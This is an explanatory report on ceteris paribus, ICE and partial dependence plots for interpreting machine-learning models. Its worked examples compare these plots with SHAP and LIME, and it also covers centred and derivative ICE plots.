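# Ceteris paribus, ICE and partial dependence plots: drawing a model's output against one or two inputs

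## What the plots have in common and what each is called

Ceteris paribus plots, individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots and partial dependence plots show how a fitted model's output changes when one or two of its inputs change and the others keep their values. Analysts use them mostly for models that are too complicated to interpret directly, such as neural networks or collections of many decision trees. All three use the same short computation. Their names come from different authors and decades, so the same plot has several names across manuals, and occasionally one name refers to two different plots.

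In this report, a fitted model is a function that takes values for a list of inputs and returns a number. For example, it might take the area, floor and building year of a flat and return a predicted price. "Fitted" means that an algorithm chose the function so that its outputs come close to the known outcomes in a set of training data. Each input is a feature, and each case in the data, with a value for every feature, is a row. "Feature" is the machine-learning word for what statisticians call a regressor or an explanatory variable (Grömping 2020, *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*). "Predictor" and "covariate" mean the same thing, and a row is also called an observation, instance or unit.

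A line graph can completely show a model with one numerical feature. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, the paper that introduced partial dependence plots, lists other options for small models: bars for one categorical feature, a contour or mesh plot for two numerical ones, and a series of small panels when one of the two is categorical. Larger models have too many combinations of values to draw. Ten features with only five possible values each already make 9,765,625. The usual solution is to plot one or two features at a time. Friedman notes that a collection of such plots can seldom describe the whole function, but it often gives helpful clues. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026), which studies models that predict the abundance of molecules, describes a curve for a one-input model as a potentially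 complete picture, curves for a two-input model as a good approximation close to the chosen row, and curves for a model with many inputs as much less informative.

### The shared operation

All the plots repeat one operation:

1. Copy a row of the data.
2. In the copy, overwrite the feature of interest with a chosen value and leave every other feature alone.
3. Run the model on the altered copy and write down the prediction.
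4. Do the same for the next chosen value, until the list is finished, and join the results with a line.

The list of chosen values is the grid. The line is a ceteris paribus curve, or CP curve, after the Latin for "other things being equal". If *f* is the model, the curve for row *i* has height *f*(*z*, other features of row *i*) at grid value *z*. *midr* (2025), the paper on an R package for interpreting models, defines the curve this way.

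The operation only requires running the model on new inputs, without refitting it or using the true outcomes, so it works on any kind of model. The literature calls this "model-agnostic". The textbook chapter *Ceteris Paribus Plots* recommends evenly spaced grid values from the smallest to the largest value in the data, and a dot on the curve at the row's own value, where the curve passes through the model's actual prediction for that row. A finer grid gives a more detailed curve but requires more model runs. For a categorical feature, the grid is the list of categories, and bars or dots replace the line. The R package that Biecek and Baniecki document in *Effects and Importances of Model Ingredients* uses up to 101 grid values by default and places them at percentiles of the feature, so they are closer together where the data are dense.

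### Interaction and dependent features

Two properties complicate the reading of these curves, and people often confuse them.

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Water helps a houseplant grow in the light but does little for it in a dark cupboard, so water and light interact. A model without interactions is called additive, because its prediction is a sum of separate contributions that each depend on only one feature.

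Features are dependent when their values go together in the data. Large flats tend to have more rooms than small ones, so area and number of rooms are dependent. Interaction is a property of the function that turns a row into a prediction, and it can occur with or without dependence. A model that prices a flat at 3,000 euros per square metre plus 5,000 euros per room is additive, so it has no interaction, however closely area and rooms go together. A gardener who assigns water and light to plants at random has independent features but can still find an interaction. An interaction gives the curves of different rows different shapes. When features are dependent, the overwriting step can produce unrealistic rows, such as a flat of 20 square metres with seven rooms.

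The sources' terms can be confusing. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013), the paper that named ICE plots, says partial dependence can mislead when the "dependence" on the remaining features is strong, and explains that this means interactions. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, uses "interaction" for what most statisticians would call the relationship between a feature and the outcome, and a few lines later for two features that interact with each other.

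### An example with four rows

One small example will serve for all the plots. The model has two features: *x*, which is a number, and *g*, which is either 0 or 1. Its prediction is

- 10 + 2*x* if *g* = 1,
- 10 − 2*x* if *g* = 0.

The data consist of four rows.

| Row | *x* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

The grid for *x* is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. For row 1, the operation produces the copies (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 1), and the model runs on each. With four rows and five grid values, the model runs twenty times in total. The example deliberately includes both complications. The model has an interaction, because the sign of the slope in *x* depends on *g*. The features are dependent, because the two rows with *g* = 1 have the small values of *x* and the two rows with *g* = 0 have the large ones.

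### One curve for every row and feature

The operation gives exactly one curve for each combination of row and feature. The four-row example thus has eight curves, four for *x* and four for *g*. Real data sets can have many more. Friedman modelled the income of shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area from 13 other answers on 9,409 questionnaires, which gives 122,317 CP curves. Nobody looks at all of them, and the three main plots are different ways of choosing among them.

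Each curve belongs to one row of the data and one feature. An ICE plot draws many rows' curves for a single feature together. A ceteris paribus plot shows a single row's curves for several features, usually in small panels side by side. A partial dependence (PD) plot averages the rows' curves for one feature into a single curve, whose height at each grid value is the mean of the rows' predictions there.

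A CP curve and an ICE curve are therefore the same thing, and the sources almost always agree on this. *midr* describes an ICE plot as a display of many CP curves, and *Ceteris Paribus Plots* calls CP curves the building blocks of ICE curves and partial dependence plots. *DALEX* (2018), the paper on an R package for explaining models, finds only one difference between ceteris paribus plots and partial dependence plots, which is that a ceteris paribus plot concerns a single observation. *Woodelf++* (2026), on fast computation for tree models, treats an ICE curve as a partial dependence plot computed from one row, which is also correct because the average of one curve is the curve itself.

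ICE plots and ceteris paribus plots are less clearly distinguished. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* uses "CP curve" for a single line and "CP plot" for any graph with one or more of these lines, including graphs that compare several models on the same row. By that usage, every ICE plot is also a CP plot. Limiting "CP plot" to graphs of one row, usually with several features, is more useful because these graphs address why that row got its prediction, while ICE plots show how a feature behaves across the data.

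### Older names, looser names and software

The oldest related plot, the conditioning plot or coplot, needs no model. It splits the data by the value of a third variable and draws one panel for each group. The handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrates it with torque against time at six temperatures. Coplots go back to the early 1990s. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) groups them with Cook's conditional response (CORE) plots from 1995 and with ICE plots, because each shows a collection of curves, whereas a partial dependence plot shows one. CORE plots closely resemble ICE plots because both fix the other features at particular values. A coplot of a model's predictions is coarser because it averages the predictions within each group of values of the other features.

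*Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (Främling, 2024) uses the name "input-output plot" for a plot of the output against one or two inputs with the others held fixed. Främling had drawn such plots in papers from 1996, considers the name the oldest in explainable AI, and regards partial dependence, ICE and ceteris paribus plots as later names for essentially the same thing. That is fair for ICE and ceteris paribus curves, but it overlooks the averaging in Friedman's definition of partial dependence.

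Friedman also had the single curve. In his 2001 paper he gives it a separate equation, just before the average, and suggests computing it for a few randomly selected rows and comparing the results with the average as a check. This is an ICE plot, though he did not call it that. Twelve years later, Goldstein and colleagues made these curves their focus and published software for them. They cite as their nearest forerunner a 2000 paper by Plate and colleagues, which plotted neural networks' predictions for one variable at a time and had no readily available implementation.

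The names "ceteris paribus profile" and "what-if plot" belong to a family of R packages around DALEX. Biecek's package description for *Ceteris Paribus Profiles* has "What-If Plots" in brackets after the title, and the early textbook draft *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* lists what-if analysis and ICE as other names for its subject. In these packages a "profile" is a curve, so a "partial dependence profile" is an ordinary partial dependence curve. The documentation of the Python version, *pyCeterisParibus*, now refers users to the package dalex. It describes ceteris paribus plots as an extension of partial dependence and ICE plots, which is historically correct, although in the computation the single curve comes first and the other plots build on it.

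The table shows where each plot sits in three common packages.

| Plot | scikit-learn (Python) | ingredients (DALEX family, R) | ICEbox (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceteris paribus plot | no separate function | `ceteris_paribus()` with one row | an ICE plot of one row |
| ICE plot | `PartialDependenceDisplay` with `kind='individual'` | `ceteris_paribus()` with many rows | the package's main plot |
| Partial dependence | `PartialDependenceDisplay` without that setting | `partial_dependence()` | a thick line over the ICE curves |

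*Ceteris Paribus Plots* notes that any tool for ICE plots will also give a CP curve if the user supplies a data set with only one row. But some software, including scikit-learn by default, derives the grid from the same data, so a single row gives a grid of only one point. It is easier to keep the full data for the grid and pick out the line for the row of interest.

"Prediction plot" is an even looser term. Kümpel and Hoffmann (2022), in *A Formal Framework for Generalized Reporting Methods in Parametric Settings*, list it with "marginal plot" and "partial dependence plot" as names for versions of one technique. In their framework, each curve is a weighted average of predictions, and the versions differ in the weights they give to the values of the other features. Putting all the weight on one row's values gives a CP curve, while weighting every row equally gives partial dependence.

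Some software uses the name "partial dependence" for a curve with yet another set of weights. *Zero-Inflated Model Lab* (2026) presents an app for count data whose "partial dependence plots" hold the other numerical features at their means and the categorical ones at a reference category. This is a CP curve for an invented average row. In an additive model with purely linear terms, holding the numerical features at their means gives the same result as averaging over the rows. The app's models, however, predict through an exponential function, and the exponential of a mean is smaller than the mean of the exponentials. Suppose the other features contribute 0 to the exponent in one row and 2 in another. The curve at the means then has a factor of *e*¹, about 2.7, where partial dependence has (1 + *e*²)/2, about 4.2. The two curves rise and fall together but differ in height, and if the model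 has interactions, their shapes can differ too.

### "Marginal" and "conditional"

Two words in the names mislead even careful readers, because each has a standard statistical meaning that fits more than one of the plots.

"Marginal plot" can refer to two different averages. The R package gbm, which fits boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees), draws partial dependence plots, but the R Documentation page for them is titled *Marginal plots of fitted gbm objects*. Apley uses "marginal plot", or M plot, for the average prediction among only those rows whose own value of the feature lies near the plotted value. Partial dependence averages over the marginal distribution of the other features, meaning their values in all rows, whatever the plotted feature was in those rows. An M plot uses only the joint distribution of the outcome and the plotted feature, and statisticians also call ignoring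 the other features marginalising. In the four-row example, the partial dependence value at *x* = 1 averages over all four rows, with *x* set to 1 in each, while an M plot with a narrow neighbourhood uses only row 1. When someone writes "marginal plot", it is safest to check whether the average runs over all rows or only nearby ones.

In "individual conditional expectation", "conditional" refers to the features held fixed. Goldstein and colleagues explain that each curve shows the predicted response as the plotted feature varies, "conditional on an observed" set of values for the others. "Individual" means that those values come from one row, and "expectation" is used because a regression model estimates the expected outcome for given inputs. A statistician who reads "conditional expectation" on a plot of *x* is likely to expect a condition on *x* itself, as in the average outcome among flats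 of 80 square metres. The DALEX family uses "conditional" in this second sense. Its "conditional dependence profile" averages CP curves with more weight on rows near the plotted value, so it is a form of M plot.

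## Ceteris paribus plots: one prediction, one feature varied

A ceteris paribus plot starts from one row whose prediction somebody wants to understand. Let the model *f* have *p* features, and let the row have the values *x*₁, …, *x*ₚ. The CP curve for feature *j* is the function

CP(*z*) = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁, *z*, *x*ⱼ₊₁, …, *x*ₚ).

Only *z* varies, so the result is a function of one input, which a line graph can show completely. *Ceteris Paribus*, a tutorial chapter that uses the DALEX packages, gives the definition in this form. When the varied feature takes the row's own value, every curve for that row is at the same height, the model's prediction for the unaltered row.

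For a numerical feature, the plot is the line through the predictions at the grid values, with a dot at the row's own value. That value often falls between two grid values, so the line can miss the dot slightly. Adding the row's value to the grid fixes this.

A categorical feature gets one bar per category, because a line would imply an order that categories don't have. Bars work less well for a feature such as a postcode, which can have thousands of categories. A classifier that gives probabilities for several classes has one curve per class. With only two classes, one curve is enough, because the second is one minus the first.

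Row 1 of the four-row example has *x* = 1 and *g* = 1. Its copies have *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and keep *g* = 1, so the predictions are 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the dot is at *x* = 1 with height 12. Row 4 has *x* = 4 and *g* = 0. Its predictions are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the dot is at *x* = 4 with height 2. The plots for *g* use bars, whose heights at *g* = 0 and *g* = 1 are 8 and 12 for row 1, and 2 and 18 for row 4. Switching *g* changes the prediction by 4 in row 1 and by 16 in row 4, because the two branches of the model are further apart at large *x*.

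### A passenger on the Titanic

A standard example uses data on 2,207 people aboard the Titanic. The textbook chapter *Datasets and models* describes the data, which cover 1,317 passengers and 890 crew. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicts the probability of survival from gender, age, class, port of embarkation, fare, and the numbers of siblings or spouses and of parents or children aboard. Class has seven categories, three for passengers and four for crew.

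Henry, a fictional passenger in the textbook, is a 47-year-old man who boarded at Cherbourg, travelled alone in first class and paid 25 pounds. The forest predicts a survival probability of 0.246 for him. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* lists the forest's predictions for six of the seven classes, with his other features unchanged.

| Class | Prediction | Difference from Henry's own |
|---|---|---|
| First (his own) | 0.246 | |
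| Second | 0.054 | −0.192 |
| Third | 0.100 | −0.146 |
| Deck crew | 0.454 | +0.208 |
| Engineering crew | 0.096 | −0.150 |
| Restaurant staff | 0.092 | −0.154 |

The change to deck crew is the largest, although the chapter's text gives restaurant staff as the largest. Every other change in the table cuts the prediction to less than half.

The bars can differ from the overall pattern in the data. People in second class survived more often than people in third, but the forest predicts a higher chance of survival for Henry in third class than in second. The bars are for a 47-year-old man with a 25-pound ticket, and the forest's predictions for such a man can differ from those for the rest of his class. The crew bars also combine a crew job with a 25-pound fare, which never occurred because crew members paid no fare.

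### Several features on one scale

You can see which features matter for a row by drawing all its curves side by side. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* does this for a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. *Data and Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes the 728 days of data from the rental company Capital Bikeshare. The eight features are season, holiday, workday, weather situation, temperature, humidity, wind speed and the number of bikes rented two days before. The model is a support vector machine, which predicts from a row's similarity to selected training rows.

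The chosen row is a winter day with good weather. The number of rentals two days before changes the prediction the most. A higher temperature would raise the predicted rentals, and a non-working day would lower them.

This comparison depends on a common vertical scale. Plotting software often stretches each curve to fill its panel, which makes a swing of 50 bikes look as large as one of 3,000. With a shared scale, a nearly flat line means the feature hardly affects the prediction for this day, at least when it changes alone. The horizontal scales still differ, so the panels compare swings over each feature's whole range. For temperature, that range includes 30 degrees, which is implausible for a winter day.

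With many features, even small panels become hard to survey. The *Ceteris Paribus* tutorial ranks the features by the area between each feature's curve and a horizontal line at the row's own prediction. In its example, a random forest predicts mortality for Steve, a 76-year-old man with cardiovascular disease. Age ranks first at 0.229, followed by kidney disease at 0.164 and cancer at 0.096, while gender scores only 0.033.

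The ranking depends on the grid. In the four-row example, row 1 has a prediction of 12, and the features can be ranked by their average distance from it. The curve for *x* is 2, 0, 2, 4 and 6 away, an average of 2.8, while the two bars for *g* are 4 and 0 away, an average of 2, so *x* ranks first. If the grid for *x* stopped at 2, its average would fall to about 1.3 and *g* would rank first, even though the model and the row are the same. A single extreme value in the data can stretch a grid and so change the ranking, so it is worth checking the range before trusting the order.

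### Several models on one row

CP curves require only a model's predictions, so curves from different kinds of models can be drawn on one graph. For the bike data, *Ceteris Paribus Plots* draws one day's temperature curve for each of four models. The linear model's curve is a straight line, and the decision tree's has a single jump. The random forest and support vector machine curves both rise smoothly and flatten at high temperatures, and the support vector machine's then falls slightly when it is very hot.

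*Data and Models* gives each model's root mean squared error, its typical error on days kept out of training: 852 bikes for the support vector machine, 881 for the random forest, 948 for the linear model and 1,056 for the tree. The two best models have nearly the same error but disagree about very hot days. The test error is an average over all days, so it is little help in judging which model is right on the hot ones. The curves show where the models disagree, so an analyst can see where to look for more data or ask someone who knows the subject.

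Models can also give different predictions for the same row. Henry's predicted survival probability is 0.432 under logistic regression, 0.307 under boosted trees, 0.246 under the random forest and 0.177 under a support vector machine. His age curves for logistic regression and the forest have a similar shape, with higher chances at young ages, but the regression's curve is steep below about age 20 and the forest's below about 13. For fare, the regression's curve rises slightly and the forest's falls, so the gap between them grows as the fare increases.

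In Steve's case, the four models differ most at the oldest ages. One model, a set of handwritten rules, predicts a jump in mortality above age 80, while the models trained on data predict a steep climb from age 60. Steve is 76, so his predicted mortality depends heavily on the choice of model.

Curves can also show that a model is unstable. The tutorial lists large local swings, isolated narrow peaks and unexpected changes of direction as warning signs, and often finds them in random forests. If a patient's predicted risk spikes at age 63 and drops back at 64, the likely cause is a few training cases rather than anything about that age. Such a spike would barely change the overall test error.

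### The curve as a line through the input space

At each grid value, the curve shows the model's own output, without averaging or a simplified substitute model. The segments between grid values are interpolated, and a finer grid makes them shorter. On a coarse grid, for instance, a sudden jump in a decision tree's output appears as a slope.

CP plots are limited because they cover little of the input space. A model with *p* features has a *p*-dimensional input space, and a CP curve follows one straight line through it, parallel to one axis. The *p* curves for a row follow *p* such lines, which cross at the row. Ten features with five values each allow 9,765,625 combinations, and the ten CP plots of one row cover 41 of them (the row itself and four alternatives for each feature). The plots contain no information about the other combinations.

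Varying one feature at a time can hide the effect of changing two together. Suppose a lender approves an application if income is at least 30 and debt is at most 10, both in thousands of euros, and refuses it otherwise. For an applicant with an income of 25 and a debt of 12, the income curve is flat at "refused" because a debt of 12 fails the rule at any income. The debt curve is also flat at "refused" because an income of 25 fails the rule at any debt. Yet the same applicant would be approved with an income of 30 and a debt of 10.

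| | Debt 12 | Debt 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Income 25** | refused | refused |
| **Income 30** | refused | approved |

The two curves cover the top row and the left column of this table, and the approval is in the remaining corner. Any importance measure based on how much the curves vary would give both features a zero, although the rule uses only these two features. For a second applicant with the same income and a debt of 8, the income curve would jump to "approved" at 30. A flat curve therefore means only that the feature has no effect while the applicant's other values stay fixed.

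The method's developers recommend it for credit decisions, among other uses. The first example in the *pyCeterisParibus* paper is a bank client who wants to know how to raise a low credit score. European law also gives some support to this kind of explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its judgment, concerns an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated assessment. The Court held that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have changed the result.

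A set of CP curves is an obvious way to do this, one feature at a time. For the lender's first applicant, the curves would show that changing income alone doesn't help, and neither does changing debt alone. This is true, but most people would conclude from it that nothing helps.

One remedy is to vary two features together, but this requires many more plots. Another is a counterfactual explanation, which gives a nearby row with a different decision, here an income of 30 and a debt of 10. Unlike a plot, a counterfactual describes only one point.

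*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old applicant with 4,000 dollars in her account, whom the bank tells to raise the balance to 14,000. She is likely to assume that 20,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money. In a complicated model, either assumption can be false. The CP curve for her balance would show whether 20,000 is enough, since it continues past 14,000 to higher values, but it can't show whether the advice will hold in two years, because her age will also have changed by then.

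### How a curve differs from a SHAP value

Many tools explain a single prediction with scores instead of curves. The best known is SHAP, which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. SHAP gives each feature a share of the gap between the row's prediction and the average prediction over a set of background data, and the shares add up to the whole gap.

In the four-row example, the four rows are the background. Their predictions are 12, 14, 4 and 2, which average 8, so row 1's gap is 12 − 8 = 4. SHAP puts row 1's values into the background rows one feature at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes in prediction.

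- If *x* goes first, setting *x* = 1 in all four rows moves the average prediction from 8 to 10, a change of +2.
- If *g* goes first, setting *g* = 1 moves the average from 8 to 15. Setting *x* = 1 as well then moves it to 12, a change of −3.

The SHAP value of *x* is the mean of +2 and −3, which is −0.5. The feature *g* gets the remaining +4.5.

For row 4, the changes from *x* are again +2 (from 8 to 10) and −3 (from 5 to 2), so *x* again gets a score of −0.5. But the CP curve climbs from 10 to 18 in row 1 and falls from 10 to 2 in row 4. Reading −0.5 to mean that a higher *x* lowers the prediction would be right for row 4 but wrong for row 1.

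The SHAP value also depends on the background data, which a CP curve does not use. The additive model prices a flat at 3,000 euros per square metre plus 5,000 per room. For a flat of 60 square metres, the SHAP value of area is 3,000 times 60 minus the average area in the background data, or 3,000 × (60 − average). That is −60,000 euros if the average is 80, and +30,000 if it is 50. The CP curve for area rises by 3,000 euros per square metre in both cases.

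*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods such as SHAP. These methods' scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, and in an additive model each feature's score depends only on its own term. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as with moderately sized neural networks, any score is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the row. So a positive score does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect.

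They also tested this on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten trained networks for each. They checked whether one could tell from the scores if raising a feature raises the output, and if the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of a row and varied the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

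The correct answers in this test are in effect short CP curves, so a CP curve would pass by construction. The result shows that people should not use SHAP scores to guess the shape of the curve, as they commonly do. It does not count against SHAP as a way of dividing up a gap.

Plotting many SHAP values does not remove the problem. Günther and colleagues plot age's SHAP values for a heart patient and the 50 most similar patients, and the values rise with age. But when they vary only this patient's age, the predicted risk falls. The other features' SHAP values also change with age, and the graph for age omits those changes. This disagreement cannot occur in an additive model, where a feature's SHAP values match its CP curve apart from a constant shift.

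The lending rule shows an advantage of SHAP. If "approved" counts as 1 and "refused" as 0, and the background is one approved applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 5, then substituting either of the refused applicant's values changes the result from 1 to 0, and substituting the other changes nothing further. Income and debt each get −0.5, so SHAP identifies both as reasons for the refusal, whereas both CP curves are flat. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* recommends using the two methods together for a complete picture. Here the combination suggests that the features act jointly, but it gives neither threshold.

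### How a curve differs from a local surrogate

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near the chosen row with a simpler one, usually a linear model with few features. To fit it, LIME generates artificial rows around the chosen row by varying all the features at once and gets the model's predictions for them. The simpler model's weights are the explanation. A CP curve varies only one feature and plots the model's exact predictions.

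A weight is a single slope, so it cannot describe a curve that bends. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* gives the example of a random forest that predicts whether a penguin is female from its measurements. For one male penguin with a bill 20.6 millimetres deep, a slightly shallower bill raises the predicted probability of "female" a little, and a much shallower one lowers it greatly. A linear model fitted close to the penguin would capture the small rise but miss the large drop, and one fitted over a wider area would blend the two.

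For the refused loan applicant, LIME's result depends on how widely it spreads its artificial rows. If they all lie close to an income of 25 and a debt of 12, the lender refuses every one and both weights are zero, which is no better than the flat curves. If they reach into the region with incomes above 30 and debts below 10, income gets a positive weight and debt a negative one, which correctly shows that both features matter. But the linear model wrongly implies that a large enough income makes up for any debt, when the lender refuses everyone with a debt of 12.

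Such an error can cost people money. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025) study customers of a car insurer who change their circumstances after receiving an explanation of their premium. They prove that a simplified model is safe to give to customers, however much money or effort the changes take, only if it never overstates the improvement they would get under the true model. LIME and SHAP do not guarantee this. An applicant who followed the linear approximation and took a second job to raise her income alone would still be refused. She could have seen this from the CP curve for income, which shows the exact effect of every change in income, but not that she should also pay off 2,000 euros of debt.

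## ICE plots: the curves of many rows together

A ceteris paribus plot shows how the model's output changes with a feature for only one row. An ICE plot draws these curves for many rows on the same axes, so readers can see whether the output changes in the same way for each row. Goldstein and colleagues use the feature's observed values as the grid, so 1,000 rows with 1,000 different values require a million model runs. A grid of 101 values requires only 101,000.

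Most ICE plots also show the partial dependence as a thick line and, as in a ceteris paribus plot, mark each row's own value with a dot.

In the four-row example, the ICE plot for *x* has four curves but shows only two lines. Rows 1 and 2 have *g* = 1 and share the line 10 + 2*x*, with dots at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. Rows 3 and 4 share the line 10 − 2*x*, with dots at *x* = 3 and *x* = 4. The lines start together at 10 and are 16 apart at *x* = 4.

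### What the shapes mean

If all the curves coincide, the prediction depends only on the plotted feature, at least for the rows in the plot. If the curves are parallel, meaning they stay the same vertical distance apart at every grid value, the other features raise or lower the prediction without changing the plotted feature's effect. If the curves have different shapes, the plotted feature interacts with at least one other feature.

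The link between parallel curves and additivity takes two lines to prove. Let *c*ᵢ be the values of row *i*'s other features and *z*₀ be any fixed grid value.

- If the model is additive in the plotted feature, so that *f*(*z*, *c*ᵢ) = *a*(*z*) + *b*(*c*ᵢ), the gap between the curves of rows *i* and *k* is *b*(*c*ᵢ) − *b*(*c*ₖ). It does not contain *z*, so the curves are parallel.
- If the curves are parallel, the gap between rows *i* and 1 is the same at *z* as at *z*₀, so *f*(*z*, *c*ᵢ) = *f*(*z*, *c*₁) + [*f*(*z*₀, *c*ᵢ) − *f*(*z*₀, *c*₁)]. The first term depends only on *z* and the second only on *c*ᵢ, so the model is additive in the plotted feature.

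The second line holds only for the rows and grid values in the plot. It also doesn't cover interactions among the other features. For example, a model that predicts *x* + *g* × *w* has parallel curves for *x*, although *g* and *w* interact.

Flexible models rarely produce exactly parallel curves, even when the true relationship is additive. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows from *Y* = *X*₁² + *X*₂ + noise and fitted a sum of smooth functions with a term for the product of *X*₁ and *X*₂, so the model could include an interaction that was absent from the true relationship. Its curves for *X*₁ were nearly identical parabolas at different heights, which showed that the extra term had contributed little. The average curve is also a parabola, but curves with different shapes could have much the same average, so it cannot show that a model is additive.

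### Centred curves and slopes

It is hard to judge by eye whether curves are parallel when they start at very different heights. The gap between two parallel curves also looks narrower where they are steep. The centred ICE plot, or c-ICE plot, removes both problems by subtracting from each curve its own value at a reference point *z**:

centred curve of row *i* at *z* = *f*(*z*, *c*ᵢ) − *f*(*z**, *c*ᵢ).

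After centring, every curve passes through zero at *z**, and parallel curves coincide. In the flat-price model, which adds 3,000 euros per square metre and 5,000 per room, the curves for area are parallel lines whose height depends on the number of rooms. Centring turns them all into the line 3,000 × (*z* − *z**).

In the four-row example, centring at *x* = 0 subtracts 10 from every curve, so rows 1 and 2 become 2*x* and rows 3 and 4 become −2*x*. Centring at *x* = 4 gives 2*x* − 8 and 8 − 2*x*, which are 16 apart on the left and meet on the right. The model and the slopes are the same in both plots. The curves always meet at the reference point, so a narrow bundle near it doesn't mean the interaction is weak there. Goldstein and colleagues found the lowest or highest observed value the easiest reference point to interpret. With the lowest value, each curve's height at the right edge is the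 total change in that row's prediction over the feature's range.

One example uses data on 506 census tracts around Boston, where a random forest predicts the median home value. The average curve for the age of a tract's homes is nearly flat, with perhaps a slight fall. The centred curves rise for some tracts and fall for others, and at the highest age they differ by as much as 14% of the observed range of home values.

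The derivative ICE plot, or d-ICE plot, shows the slopes of the ICE curves. If the model is additive in the plotted feature, the slope curves of all rows coincide. A second panel usually gives the standard deviation of the slopes at each grid value, which is zero where the slopes are equal. In the four-row example, the slopes are +2, +2, −2 and −2 at every *x*, so their standard deviation is 2. In the Boston data, the slopes for age are close to zero in all tracts up to an age of about 60, and above that they are positive in some tracts and negative in others. The d-ICE plot shows that the interaction is in the upper part of the age range, which is harder to see in the other two plots.

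Slopes are awkward to estimate for models made of decision trees because their curves are staircases, with a slope of zero on each step and an undefined slope at each jump. The original software therefore smooths every curve before it estimates the slopes, so the height and width of any peak depend partly on the smoothing. The textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* also calls the derivative plot slow to compute and rather impractical. Version 1.2 of ICEbox, from January 2026, partly addresses the speed problem with a faster method for the derivatives and an option to run on several processors.

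### Colouring by a second feature

Curves of different shapes show that the plotted feature interacts with another feature, but not which one. One way to find it is to colour each curve by its row's value of a candidate feature, with one colour per category or a light-to-dark scale for numbers. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the Boston curves for age by whether a tract's homes have more rooms than the median tract. The predicted value generally rises with age in tracts with more rooms and falls in tracts with fewer.

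Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, use a known formula with five features, in which only *x*₁ and *x*₂ interact, through the term 10 sin(π*x*₁*x*₂). When they colour the curves for *x*₁ by *x*₂, the colours fall into order. The curves are almost flat for small *x*₂, and rise and then fall for large *x*₂. When they colour the same curves by *x*₄, the colours are jumbled.

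Colouring works best on centred curves, because the colours in an uncentred plot can fall into order without any interaction. In the flat-price model, colouring the uncentred area curves by number of rooms gives neat bands simply because each extra room adds 5,000 euros, and centring the curves removes these bands.

Dependent features are a second source of error, which centring does not fix. Suppose an analyst colours the four rows' curves for *x* by each row's own value of *x*. The two light curves (*x* = 1 and 2) rise and the two dark ones (*x* = 3 and 4) fall, so the colours separate them perfectly. But the slope depends on *g*, which happens to be correlated with *x* in these rows. In the Boston data, the number of rooms could likewise be a proxy for another feature of a tract, such as its wealth.

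### A simulation with a flat average

Goldstein and colleagues' best-known example is a simulation of 1,000 rows from

*Y* = 0.2*X*₁ − 5*X*₂ + 10*X*₂ (only if *X*₃ ≥ 0) + noise.

The three features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. When *X*₃ is negative, as it is in about half the rows, *Y* falls by 5 for each unit increase in *X*₂. Otherwise it rises by 5. The fitted model consists of boosted trees that can combine up to three features.

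The ICE plot for *X*₂ shows two bundles of nearly straight lines, one rising steeply and one falling steeply. Their average is nearly flat because the two bundles cancel. A scatter plot of *Y* against *X*₂ shows a strong relationship, but anyone who looked only at the average curve would conclude that *X*₂ hardly matters.

In the formula, a row's curve for *X*₃ is flat until zero, changes there by 10 times the row's value of *X*₂, and is flat again after that. A row with *X*₂ = 0.5 jumps by 5, and one with *X*₂ = −0.5 drops by 5. The average is again nearly flat. In the fitted model, the slopes differ between rows almost only for *X*₃ between −0.025 and 0.025, and their standard deviation peaks near zero, so the d-ICE plot shows the switch in the right place. The switch in the formula happens at a single point, but the fitted trees and the smoothing spread it over a width of 0.05, which covers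 about 25 of the 1,000 observed values.

This example is unusually favourable to ICE plots. The noise is small compared with the effect, the features are independent, and the two groups of rows are the same size, so the cancellation is almost complete.

### Depression treatment and white wine

The cancellation also appears in a clinical trial for depression. Goldstein and colleagues analyzed data from the 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, leaving out the placebo group. The outcome is the Hamilton depression score after 15 weeks, where lower means less depressed. The two treatments had not differed significantly in an additive linear model. Goldstein and colleagues predicted the score from the treatment and 37 other features with a more flexible model, a sum of many small trees that can include interactions.

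Treatment has only two values, so each patient's curve is a line between two points. The average line is flat, but the patients' lines cross. The predicted difference between the treatments ranges from −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the observed range of scores and described in the paper as highly significant clinically. Colouring the lines by marital status shows that the model generally predicts better results with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

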